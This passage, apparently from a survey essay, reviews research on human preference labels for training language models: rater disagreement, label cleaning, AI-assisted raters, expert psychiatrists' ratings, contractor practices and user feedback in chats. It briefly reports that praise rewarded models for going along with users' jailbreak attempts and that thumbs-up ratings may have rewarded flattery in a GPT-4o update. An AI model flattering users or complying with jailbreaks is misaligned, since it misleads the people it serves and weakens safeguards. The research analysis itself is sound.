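Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting discards information contained in disagreement. The amount of data could explain part of the difference, since keeping every rating provides about 5,500, using one rating per response gives at most 1,761, and requiring full agreement leaves only about 260. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes or no did somewhat worse, cutting the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. The models evidently benefited from information about how strongly people felt and in what proportions.

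This result doesn't show that the less toxic model served people with minority views better, because it still gives everyone the same answer. Whether it does depends partly on whose ratings it was trained on. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and the model trained on women's ratings produced text about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than the one trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants', raised a model's score for emotional awareness by about 5 points.

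These differences do not mean that one group taught the models better values. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, so they may simply disagree with GPT-4o-mini about what emotional awareness looks like. Participants within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44, so a developer who trained one reward model per demographic group would still be averaging over most of the disagreement.

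### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also create disagreement where little exists. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Two people who accept both answers may choose different ones if a form allows only one.

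Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. The third response in the list was the top choice on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that their choices follow shared cultural or historical views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such views, because some participants defended a losing response on coherent local or practical grounds.

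The researchers did not train a reward model, and a real one would not necessarily discard the runners-up, since it could give two equally acceptable answers almost the same score. The runners-up would be lost mostly through optimisation with a weak penalty. Recording whether each answer is acceptable, which preference labels leave out, would help a developer see when losing them matters.

### Separating opinion from error

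The main objection to keeping disagreement is that it also keeps mistakes. A wide range of scores may mean that a response divides people or that it confuses them, because the theory behind the method treats momentary lapses as hidden context. Group rewards can preserve the judgments of a cluster of bad raters. RGPO avoids both problems by treating stable differences of opinion as mistakes, which is no better if the goal is to learn what people want.

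Repeated items and rater identities can settle part of this. Suppose 60% of labels on a pair favour the short answer. The split could arise in several ways:

| Source of the 60 to 40 split | Two raters agree | One rater repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes, no slips | 52% | 100% |
| Fixed tastes, and each label has a 10% chance of a slip | 52% | 82% |
| Everyone is undecided and leans towards short | 52% | 52% |
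| Everyone prefers short but slips 40% of the time | 52% | 52% |

Raters agree equally often in every row, so no analysis of single, anonymous labels on this pair could distinguish the rows. Asking the same people again distinguishes fixed tastes from the other cases. It doesn't distinguish indecision from frequent slips, but neither is a firm preference that a developer should try to serve.

Knowing which rater made each choice helps distinguish taste from carelessness, even without repeated judgments, when the taste affects many pairs. A rater who chose the shorter answer in 18 of 20 pairs will probably do so in the next, whereas a careless rater's earlier choices predict little.

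Like the repeated ratings discussed earlier, rater identities can't separate a consistent error from a settled taste, because both form a clear pattern across pairs. Separating them takes outside information, such as a fact check. Reliability weights are appropriate for a question about the dose of a medicine, where a steady dissenter is wrong, but on the length of an answer they would discount a rater who has made no mistake. If raters have what Coyne calls authority, disagreeing with the majority isn't an error on any subject.

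Developers often lack the data to run either test. HelpSteer2 does not include rater identities, and each participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rated only five responses, too few to reveal much about any one person.

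## Whether better raters and cleaner data give better models

Developers can clean preference labels after collecting them, or change who does the rating and under what conditions. Xu and colleagues found that a policy's win rate doesn't always rise with its accuracy at ranking pairs, so either approach may improve the labels without improving the model. It therefore matters whether researchers only examined the labels or also trained a policy on them.

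### Checking labels against reward models

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with the choices of eight reward models, picked for doing well on RewardBench, a test of how accurately reward models rank pairs of responses.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | All pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
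|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All 8 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 22.3% |

The first two rows make up about 26% of the data, which Yeh and colleagues call unreliable. To find out what was wrong with these labels, they had three annotators re-judge 40 pairs from each row. The annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained each answer.

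Some labels that no reward model agreed with were obvious mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the overruled labels in this group to mislabelling. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 33 overruled labels, so about 21 of the 40 labels sampled would be clear mistakes. If that sample is typical, such mistakes account for roughly 4% of the whole dataset. There must be others among the pairs on which the reward models were divided.

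In the rest of the 26%, where the three annotators disagreed with one another, Yeh and colleagues traced only 2% of cases to mislabelling. Most came from questions of taste, different ideas about what makes a response good, or different thresholds for calling it good enough. In other pairs, both responses were bad. If both explain how to cheat in an exam, a rater has no sensible way to choose the less harmful one but must still pick one.

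Yeh and colleagues designed their cleaning method, Source-Aware Cleaning, around these causes. It reverses the labels that none of the eight reward models agree with. It removes the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agree with the rater, because both responses in those pairs are often bad. It keeps everything else to preserve differences of opinion. By the figures above, this reverses about 7% of the labels and removes about 8% of the pairs.

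The researchers trained policies by applying DPO to Llama-3-8B with the original labels and with labels cleaned in eleven ways, then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers to 100 prompts. Source-Aware Cleaning performed best. The model trained on its labels won or tied against the model trained on the original labels 77% of the time. The method beat simpler rules that reversed or removed every label with little support, and rules that followed GPT-4o's own verdicts. With three other training methods, its win-or-tie rate was 71% to 73%. Because these rates include ties, they are not comparable with ordinary win rates.

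GPT-4o may also favour the same kinds of answers as the reward models used for cleaning. Highly ranked reward models are often trained on AI-labelled datasets such as UltraFeedback, so cleaning with them could bring the labels closer to AI judges' preferences but no closer to people's. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on data treated the same way as its training data. Removing awkward pairs from a test makes it easier, so this increase is weak evidence of a better model.

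### Checking a dataset against itself

A developer can also look for suspect labels without outside reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of pairs, so the models on average still favoured the rejected response after training on those labels.

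Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs to see whether negative gaps indicated mistakes. The original labels matched GPT-4's 95.6% of the time in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. They then sorted the training data by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data about as useful as normal data.

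We would expect this result if the method had grouped the mistaken labels together, but also if it had grouped the labels of a minority with consistent tastes, because reversing those labels would make them match the majority's.

In one version of their method, Wang and colleagues replace each label with a target probability, $\sigma(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average gap. In one pair, a rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of practical advice on studying for a test. The gap was −5.86, so the target for the rater's choice is about 0.3%, which nearly reverses the label. In another pair, two similar questions about a user's running plans had a gap close to zero, so the target is about 50% and the reward model learns to score them about equally.

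Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward models to train policies from Llama-2-7B. GPT-4-turbo compared each policy with one trained by ordinary RLHF, using 100 examples per test. Some comparisons were ties.

| Test | Lowest-gap labels reversed: wins and losses | Target probabilities: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66 and 10 | 69 and 7 |
| Helpfulness | 20 and 20 | 24 and 16 |
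| Summaries like the training data | 53 and 42 | 64 and 28 |
| Summaries of unfamiliar material | 53 and 35 | 61 and 34 |

Reversing suspect labels made the policy much safer but no more helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts may be noisier, or that helpfulness and safety conflict. The second explanation fits the inconsistency Siththaranjan and colleagues found when they combined helpfulness and safety labels. Reversing labels may have corrected mistakes but also favoured safety where the two aims conflicted.

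The policies trained with target probabilities also did better on two sets of general questions. Their average score on MT-bench rose from 5.82 to 6.32 out of 10, and they scored 55.3% against ordinary RLHF on Arena-Hard. But their Arena-Hard answers were about 14% longer, and AI judges may reward length.

Like the Cleanlab program that Pan and colleagues used, this method can't detect a bias that most raters share. Reversing the labels it flags could strengthen such a bias, because the flagged labels will include some from careful raters who avoided it. Outside reward models help only if they don't have the same bias.

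### Raters with tools

Cleaning relies on existing human judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people make new judgements and used language models to extend them to a far larger dataset. The team, from the company Skywork AI, collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. They checked a small set of pairs and wrote or corrected the criteria for judging them. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. They focused the next round on new pairs similar to those the reward model had judged wrongly or with low confidence.

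The second stage used language models and reward models to process the remaining millions of pairs without human help. It kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its label, and otherwise left the decision to language models. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further.

Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the result. Of those trained only on the 26 million pairs, the best has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The strongest earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an early version of the project, training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the earlier model's score, while training on 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their initial reward model.

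To find out what people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated one round with parts missing. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples was worth 0.9 points. A second experiment varied what the people had to work with:

| What raters had | Reward model's average score |
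|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on how to judge the pair | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The raters labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from ordinary comparisons may not be real, though the 3.2-point gain almost certainly is. Under the full procedure, raters had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, but they remained responsible for the final choice.

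This is some of the best evidence that people add information, because language models working alone added almost nothing. But ordinary side-by-side comparisons barely helped either. Raters seem to have helped because they could find out whether a response was correct. Stronger language models might now do more of this checking alone, and Liu and colleagues mention that their AI judges may have been too weak.

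The ablation experiments measured only reward models. Liu and colleagues report that their finished reward models also do well in later training, but that doesn't show how much of a policy's improvement comes from the human checks.

### When raters see an AI's opinion first

The AI-written notes described the sort of response Skywork's raters should look for. Such help can also anchor raters, drawing their answers towards the AI's. This can be harmful even when the AI is more accurate than the raters, as a hypothetical panel shows.

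Suppose each rater is right 75.5% of the time, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's labels, and their errors are independent. Now suppose an AI that is right 85% of the time suggests an answer before they choose. Each rater follows the suggestion half the time and otherwise judges as before.

| | No suggestion | AI suggestion first |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 75.5% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 63% | 75% |
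| A majority of five is right | 90% | 88% |
| A majority of five is right when the AI is wrong | 90% | 28% |

Individual raters become more accurate and agree more often, so scores on the usual quality checks improve. But the majority verdict gets slightly worse because raters now share some errors that used to be independent. When the AI gets a pair wrong, the panel now usually makes the same mistake.

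If developers collect only one label per pair, the suggestion still looks worthwhile in this example, since 80% is better than 75.5%. But the remaining errors now occur where the AI is weak, and a reward model can learn consistent errors more easily than random ones.

Measuring anchoring requires questions with known answers. Some raters would see no suggestion, some a correct one and some a deliberately wrong one. The drop in accuracy after wrong suggestions would show how much raters relied on the suggestion over their own judgment. The Skywork experiment had no condition with wrong suggestions. Its raters had some protection against anchoring because a search result or a failed program can contradict the AI, but raters have no such check when deciding which of two apologies sounds more sincere.

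### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Better-qualified raters should make fewer mistakes, but they won't necessarily agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate responses to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, at several levels of severity. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 responses each. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist rated all 360 from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

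The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
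| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical outlooks, partly because it was so regular. The raters agreed least on Boundaries, the factor that covered whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2, a pattern that careless raters would not produce.

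Interviews with the raters afterwards explained this result. Rater C gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because the model has so little information about a user's culture and circumstances. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. In general, Rater A was most concerned about whether a response could hurt someone, while Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would put people off seeking help.

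Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion could resolve this disagreement only if someone gave up a defensible view of good care. They also object to averaging the ratings, because a 4 and a 2 average to a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

The ICC and alpha that Jafari and colleagues used both count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, so the figures are less damaging for preference labels than they look. Such a difference alone can push alpha below zero, so −0.203 doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked responses in opposite orders. A constant difference would cancel out if a developer used the ratings only to compare responses. But Rater C gave nearly identical marks for boundaries, and those marks would hardly ever favour one response over another, so the other two psychiatrists would decide almost every comparison on boundaries.

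The evidence for coherent outlooks is also uneven. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interpret Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that Rater C saw more danger. If 5 was best, Rater C was the strictest about empathy and boundaries but the most relaxed about harm, and that is harder to reconcile with a single outlook. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after giving them, and nobody rated a response twice, so the study can't show how stable their judgements were. Because only one person represented each outlook, it also can't distinguish the effect of a school of thought from that of an individual's habits.

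Disagreement was greater on some dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD. Responses that might reinforce hallucinations had about the same spread as those about suicide.

Psychiatrists can agree well on other tasks. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, in which clinicians' agreement on diagnoses ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78. Clinicians making a diagnosis have written criteria and a patient to examine, but neither is available for judging a single message to an unknown person, and the message's effects may take years to appear.

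Expertise therefore helps most when there is something for the expert to check. Some of the dispute over boundaries could become checkable if the form asked separately whether the response said it came from an AI and whether it needed to. The first question has a factual answer, and on the second a developer could follow one standard or record the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues favour recording it, by asking experts to state their outlook before rating and keeping the labels from each outlook separate. They did not train a model, so the study doesn't show whether expert labels, averaged or separated, would produce a better chatbot than labels from ordinary raters.

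### The contractors who rate ChatGPT

Most raters work under less favourable conditions than three psychiatrists in a research project. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. By his account, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the ratings run from 1 to 7.

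The design could reduce some of the problems described earlier. Writing a summary makes a rater decide what an unclear prompt means before judging the answers, although the rater may still guess wrong. Contractors also have instructions to mark down sycophancy, which untrained raters may reward. In Coyne's terms, these contractors are mostly an extension of OpenAI's judgement, so clear instructions are essential.

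Yet one contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. If so, two raters could follow the rules correctly and still give opposite labels, and more careful raters would not help. The same contractor called the work "very rote", though it reportedly pays over $50 an hour. The project does not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. Another team may do that, but these ratings alone could miss confident errors like those that misled people in the study by Wen and colleagues.

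Some contractors have used AI to judge model outputs for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several lost their jobs for it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives more details from the investigation. One worker said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that "tons" of people in groups of thousands have been caught. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the raters, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

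The rules also bar the people who audit contractors from using AI detectors, which the guidelines call unreliable. Auditors instead look for repetitive phrasing, many em dashes or unusually fast work. These signs can reveal that a chatbot wrote a critique, but they are much less likely to reveal that a rater asked a chatbot which response is better and then wrote the critique by hand. They could also lead to false accusations against people who naturally write that way.

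Secret use of AI has the same effect as the suggestions in the hypothetical panel. If raters consult the same chatbot half the time, they agree more often but share its mistakes. The developer also pays for human judgement and gets something it could have generated itself. Skywork's raters used AI assistants too, but openly and under rules against leaving the whole decision to the AI. A ban on all AI tools protects the independence of raters' judgements, but it removes help that, in Skywork's case, was associated with much better labels.

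Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Deliberately picking the worst does more damage. If 5% of raters choose at random, the better response's lead shrinks to 95% of its previous size, and a developer needs about 11% more labels to make up for it. If 5% deliberately pick the response they think is worse, each also cancels a conscientious rater's vote, so the lead shrinks to 90% and the developer needs about 23% more.

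Those figures assume that such raters are spread evenly over the data and that the others do their best. The reporting is based on a handful of anonymous workers, so it can't show how common either habit is. The journalists also didn't measure the accuracy of the labels or the effect on ChatGPT. OpenAI could estimate the accuracy by slipping in pairs with known answers, but it would have to train a model with and without the suspect raters' labels to learn the effect.

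## Corrections that users give in conversation

People who use a chatbot also judge its answers, usually without anyone asking them to. Someone who asked how to wash a wool jumper can write back "I tried that and it shrank", which a hired rater comparing two answers could not have known. Users also know what they meant, and a clear correction gets them a better answer. But they write to get help, not to label data, so a developer first has to work out which of their messages are judgements.

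### Finding feedback in ordinary chats

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such messages into five types. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing offensive and non-English chats left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. The examples in the table are invented, but the counts come from the paper.

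| Type of feedback | Example for the jumper question | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I meant how do I wash it by hand?" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the hot water?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, hot water shrinks wool." | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Thanks or praise | "Great, that worked!" | 9 |

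Praise is rare, partly because satisfied users often just leave. A correction also helps the user get a better answer, while a thank-you doesn't.

A million chats are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the list of types to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to copy out the passages that contained feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the researcher had found. It therefore missed more than four in ten of the researcher's passages, and more than half of what it marked was not feedback by the researcher's standard. On the full collection, it produced about 174,000 examples.

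Some of these mistakes are debatable, because a follow-up question can be a complaint or just the next thing the user wants to know. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million chats from people who shared their logs in return for free access to OpenAI's models. It classified about 38% of the messages after the first as feedback, leaving out those that only repeated a request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. The sample is small, but a gap this wide suggests that the studies also define feedback differently. Liu, Zhang and Choi also found that automatic detection remained poor even with their improved instructions. GPT-4o-mini caught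 only 36% of the feedback when it had to label every message, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were less clear and specific than average, and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who thanked the model for going along with their jailbreak attempts. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reward it for complying with jailbreaks, much as thumbs-up ratings may have rewarded flattery in the GPT-4o update. Most complaints were not about refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses.

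### From a message to a training example

The simplest way to use feedback is to keep only whether the user was pleased. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three pretrained models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. One annotator preferred the trained models' outputs to those of the original models between 69% and 82% of the time. But the original models had not been trained to chat, so imitating answers that users hadn't praised might have helped nearly as much.

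A developer can also use the text of the complaint by showing a model the question, the first answer and the complaint, and asking for a better answer. The developer then trains the policy to give the better answer directly after the original question, either by imitation or by DPO with the first answer as the rejected one.

The policy has to produce that better answer without seeing the complaint, which is a problem when the complaint contains new information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is better for this user, but training on it teaches the model that people who ask for pasta want it vegan. The user's second message adds a preference that the first one left out, so neither the user nor the model made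 a mistake. If the user had instead pointed out that the recipe left out the boiling time, the correction would have helped everyone who asks for pasta.

### The evidence that corrections are noisy

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints improves training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to randomly chosen questions and to questions whose original answer had drawn a complaint. It answered the second group twice, once from the question alone and once after also seeing the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate each set of answers, using 20,000 conversations each time. Because the same model wrote every new answer, comparing the two sets from the second group separates the value of the feedback from the value of copying a stronger model.

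GPT-4 graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the test. WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. WildBench scores can fall below zero.

| Chats | Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
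| LMSYS | Random questions | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | Complaints, feedback hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | Complaints, feedback shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat | Complaints, feedback hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat | Complaints, feedback shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the feedback raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered every score by 4 to 20 points and left Vicuna below its starting score. KTO, a method that used only whether users were pleased, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

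Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. Their comparison of answers written with and without user feedback fits this explanation. Given only the original question, a reward model scored the answer written with feedback higher just 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When it was also given the user's complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. The feedback had evidently changed the answers in the direction users asked for. But even with the complaint included, the reward model did not generally score them above answers that a strong model wrote without feedback.

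### The reply that automatic judges hide the benefit

In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the judge. To show this, they created errors whose correction they could verify. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini-3-Flash introduce one error at a time. It reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command that deletes inactive accounts, so that the command deletes every account.

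This gave 2,000 corrupted answers, each with a short simulated user message explaining the fix. Annotators checked 64 of the answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong. The study also used 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public chat collections. Two models, Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer once with the feedback and once without it.

A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged the revisions in two ways. It first checked each one against the feedback to see whether the problem was fixed. Separately, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the revision written with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should always choose the one written with feedback.

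| Answers | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge prefers revision with feedback | Judge prefers revision without | Judge picks the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 54.6% |
| Corrupted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 51.2% | 34.3% | 80.8% |
| Real chats | Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 32.5% | 55.4% | 34.0% |
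| Real chats | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 35.0% | 51.8% | 54.0% |

The paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for Qwen on the corrupted answers instead of 42.7% and 77.9%, which makes the gain 32 points rather than 35. With either set of figures, feedback helped both models fix more problems, and helped the weaker one more. Less detailed feedback still helped, but not as much. When the simulated user named the problem without giving the solution, the gains were about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. When the user only said that something was wrong, the gains were about 3 and 10 points.

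The judge often did not reward these fixes. In real chats where only Gemini's revision with feedback had solved the problem, the judge still preferred the other one 63% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two reasons. A model that revises without feedback tends to improve style, such as formatting and tone, and judges rate such changes highly. A judge may also be unable to detect errors that it couldn't have fixed itself. To test the second idea, they had Gemini-3-Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% on questions where it had needed feedback.

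If this is right, automatic evaluation misses the corrections that contribute most, which are those that supply information the model lacks. A judge model that lacks the same information will rate these corrections as unhelpful.

However, the style explanation seems to account for more of the failures than the paper's title suggests. In a preliminary check, the judge compared each corrupted answer with the original and chose the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error. Even if all its failures in that check fell among the 205 hard cases behind the 54.6% figure, it would still have recognised the error in more than three-quarters of them. The judge could evidently detect most of these errors when the two answers were otherwise the same, but overlooked them when the answers also differed in other ways. Early results with another reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, also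 suggest that the blind spot is not universal, since the judge picked the only fixed answer 95% of the time.

### What the reply leaves unanswered

Liu and colleagues found that training on corrections lowered scores on harder questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, but included the feedback in the prompt when models revised their answers. A model told to restore a missing condition will usually do so, but it is disputed whether it then answers other people's questions better without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training too, but did not test this. Judge bias could explain part of the drop on WildBench if training on corrections made answers less polished. It would not easily explain why the same kind of judge gave those models higher marks on MT-Bench.

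The results on real chats are also much less certain than those on corrupted answers. When annotators checked whether revisions had addressed the feedback, their agreement with the automatic scores had a kappa of 0.81 for corrupted answers but only 0.24 for real ones. This low agreement makes both the share of problems fixed and the judge's apparent failures less certain. For example, if both of Gemini's revisions fixed the problem in 700 of the 1,000 real chats, and the scorer wrongly failed one in ten of the revisions written without feedback in those chats, then either choice would have been reasonable in up to 70 of the 215 cases where the judge supposedly had one right choice.

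The judge also did not know what the user had said. If the feedback expressed a personal wish, the judge would not be wrong to prefer the other answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini-3-Flash remove feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. It kept 47.9% of the feedback. A reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions, so some personal requests probably remained.

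That 47.9% helps reconcile the two papers. Roughly half of the feedback in these chats would improve the answer for anyone, while the other half mostly applies to one person or situation. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds together, so their result shows that unfiltered corrections can make a general model worse, but the universal half alone might have made it better. The personal half isn't noise either, provided the model can link each correction to the person who gave it.

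### Models trained on users' messages

Jin and colleagues summarised each WildChat user's preferences from that person's earlier messages and placed the summary beside the question during training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote an answer in response to the user's next message, and DPO trained it to prefer the rewrite. The summary lets the model learn that one user wants statistics without learning that everybody does. They trained a comparison model the same way, except that it wrote its new answers without seeing the old answer or the user's next message.

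The table's first results column gives the share of real users' later questions on which o3, acting as the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original answer. The other two columns give results on standard tests that involve no particular user.

| Model | Real users' questions | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Rewrites without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
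| Rewrites with the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |

Most of the improvement came without the users' corrections. The corrections added another 5.7 points on real users' questions and about one point or less on the standard tests, as one would expect if much of their content is personal. Ten people preferred the final model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they did not compare the two kinds of rewriting.

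The result depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the first answer, along with prompts that looked poor. Without these filters, the gain on real users' questions fell from about 23 points to 2.5. This counts against the argument that automatic judges reject the most useful corrections, because the model improved far more when an automatic judge chose the training data. But the filters also removed bad prompts, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from rejecting bad corrections.

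Some of the noise may have come from the experiment itself. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's but kept the users' replies. One user's complaint, "i said 2000 + word", was about ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's might have been long enough.

They also tested corrections in mathematics, with simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step in a solution but did not explain how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the errors were because human annotators had marked them, so they were more reliable than most real users would be. The experiment also lacked a comparison with rewrites made without the hints.

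Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the answer it follows:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

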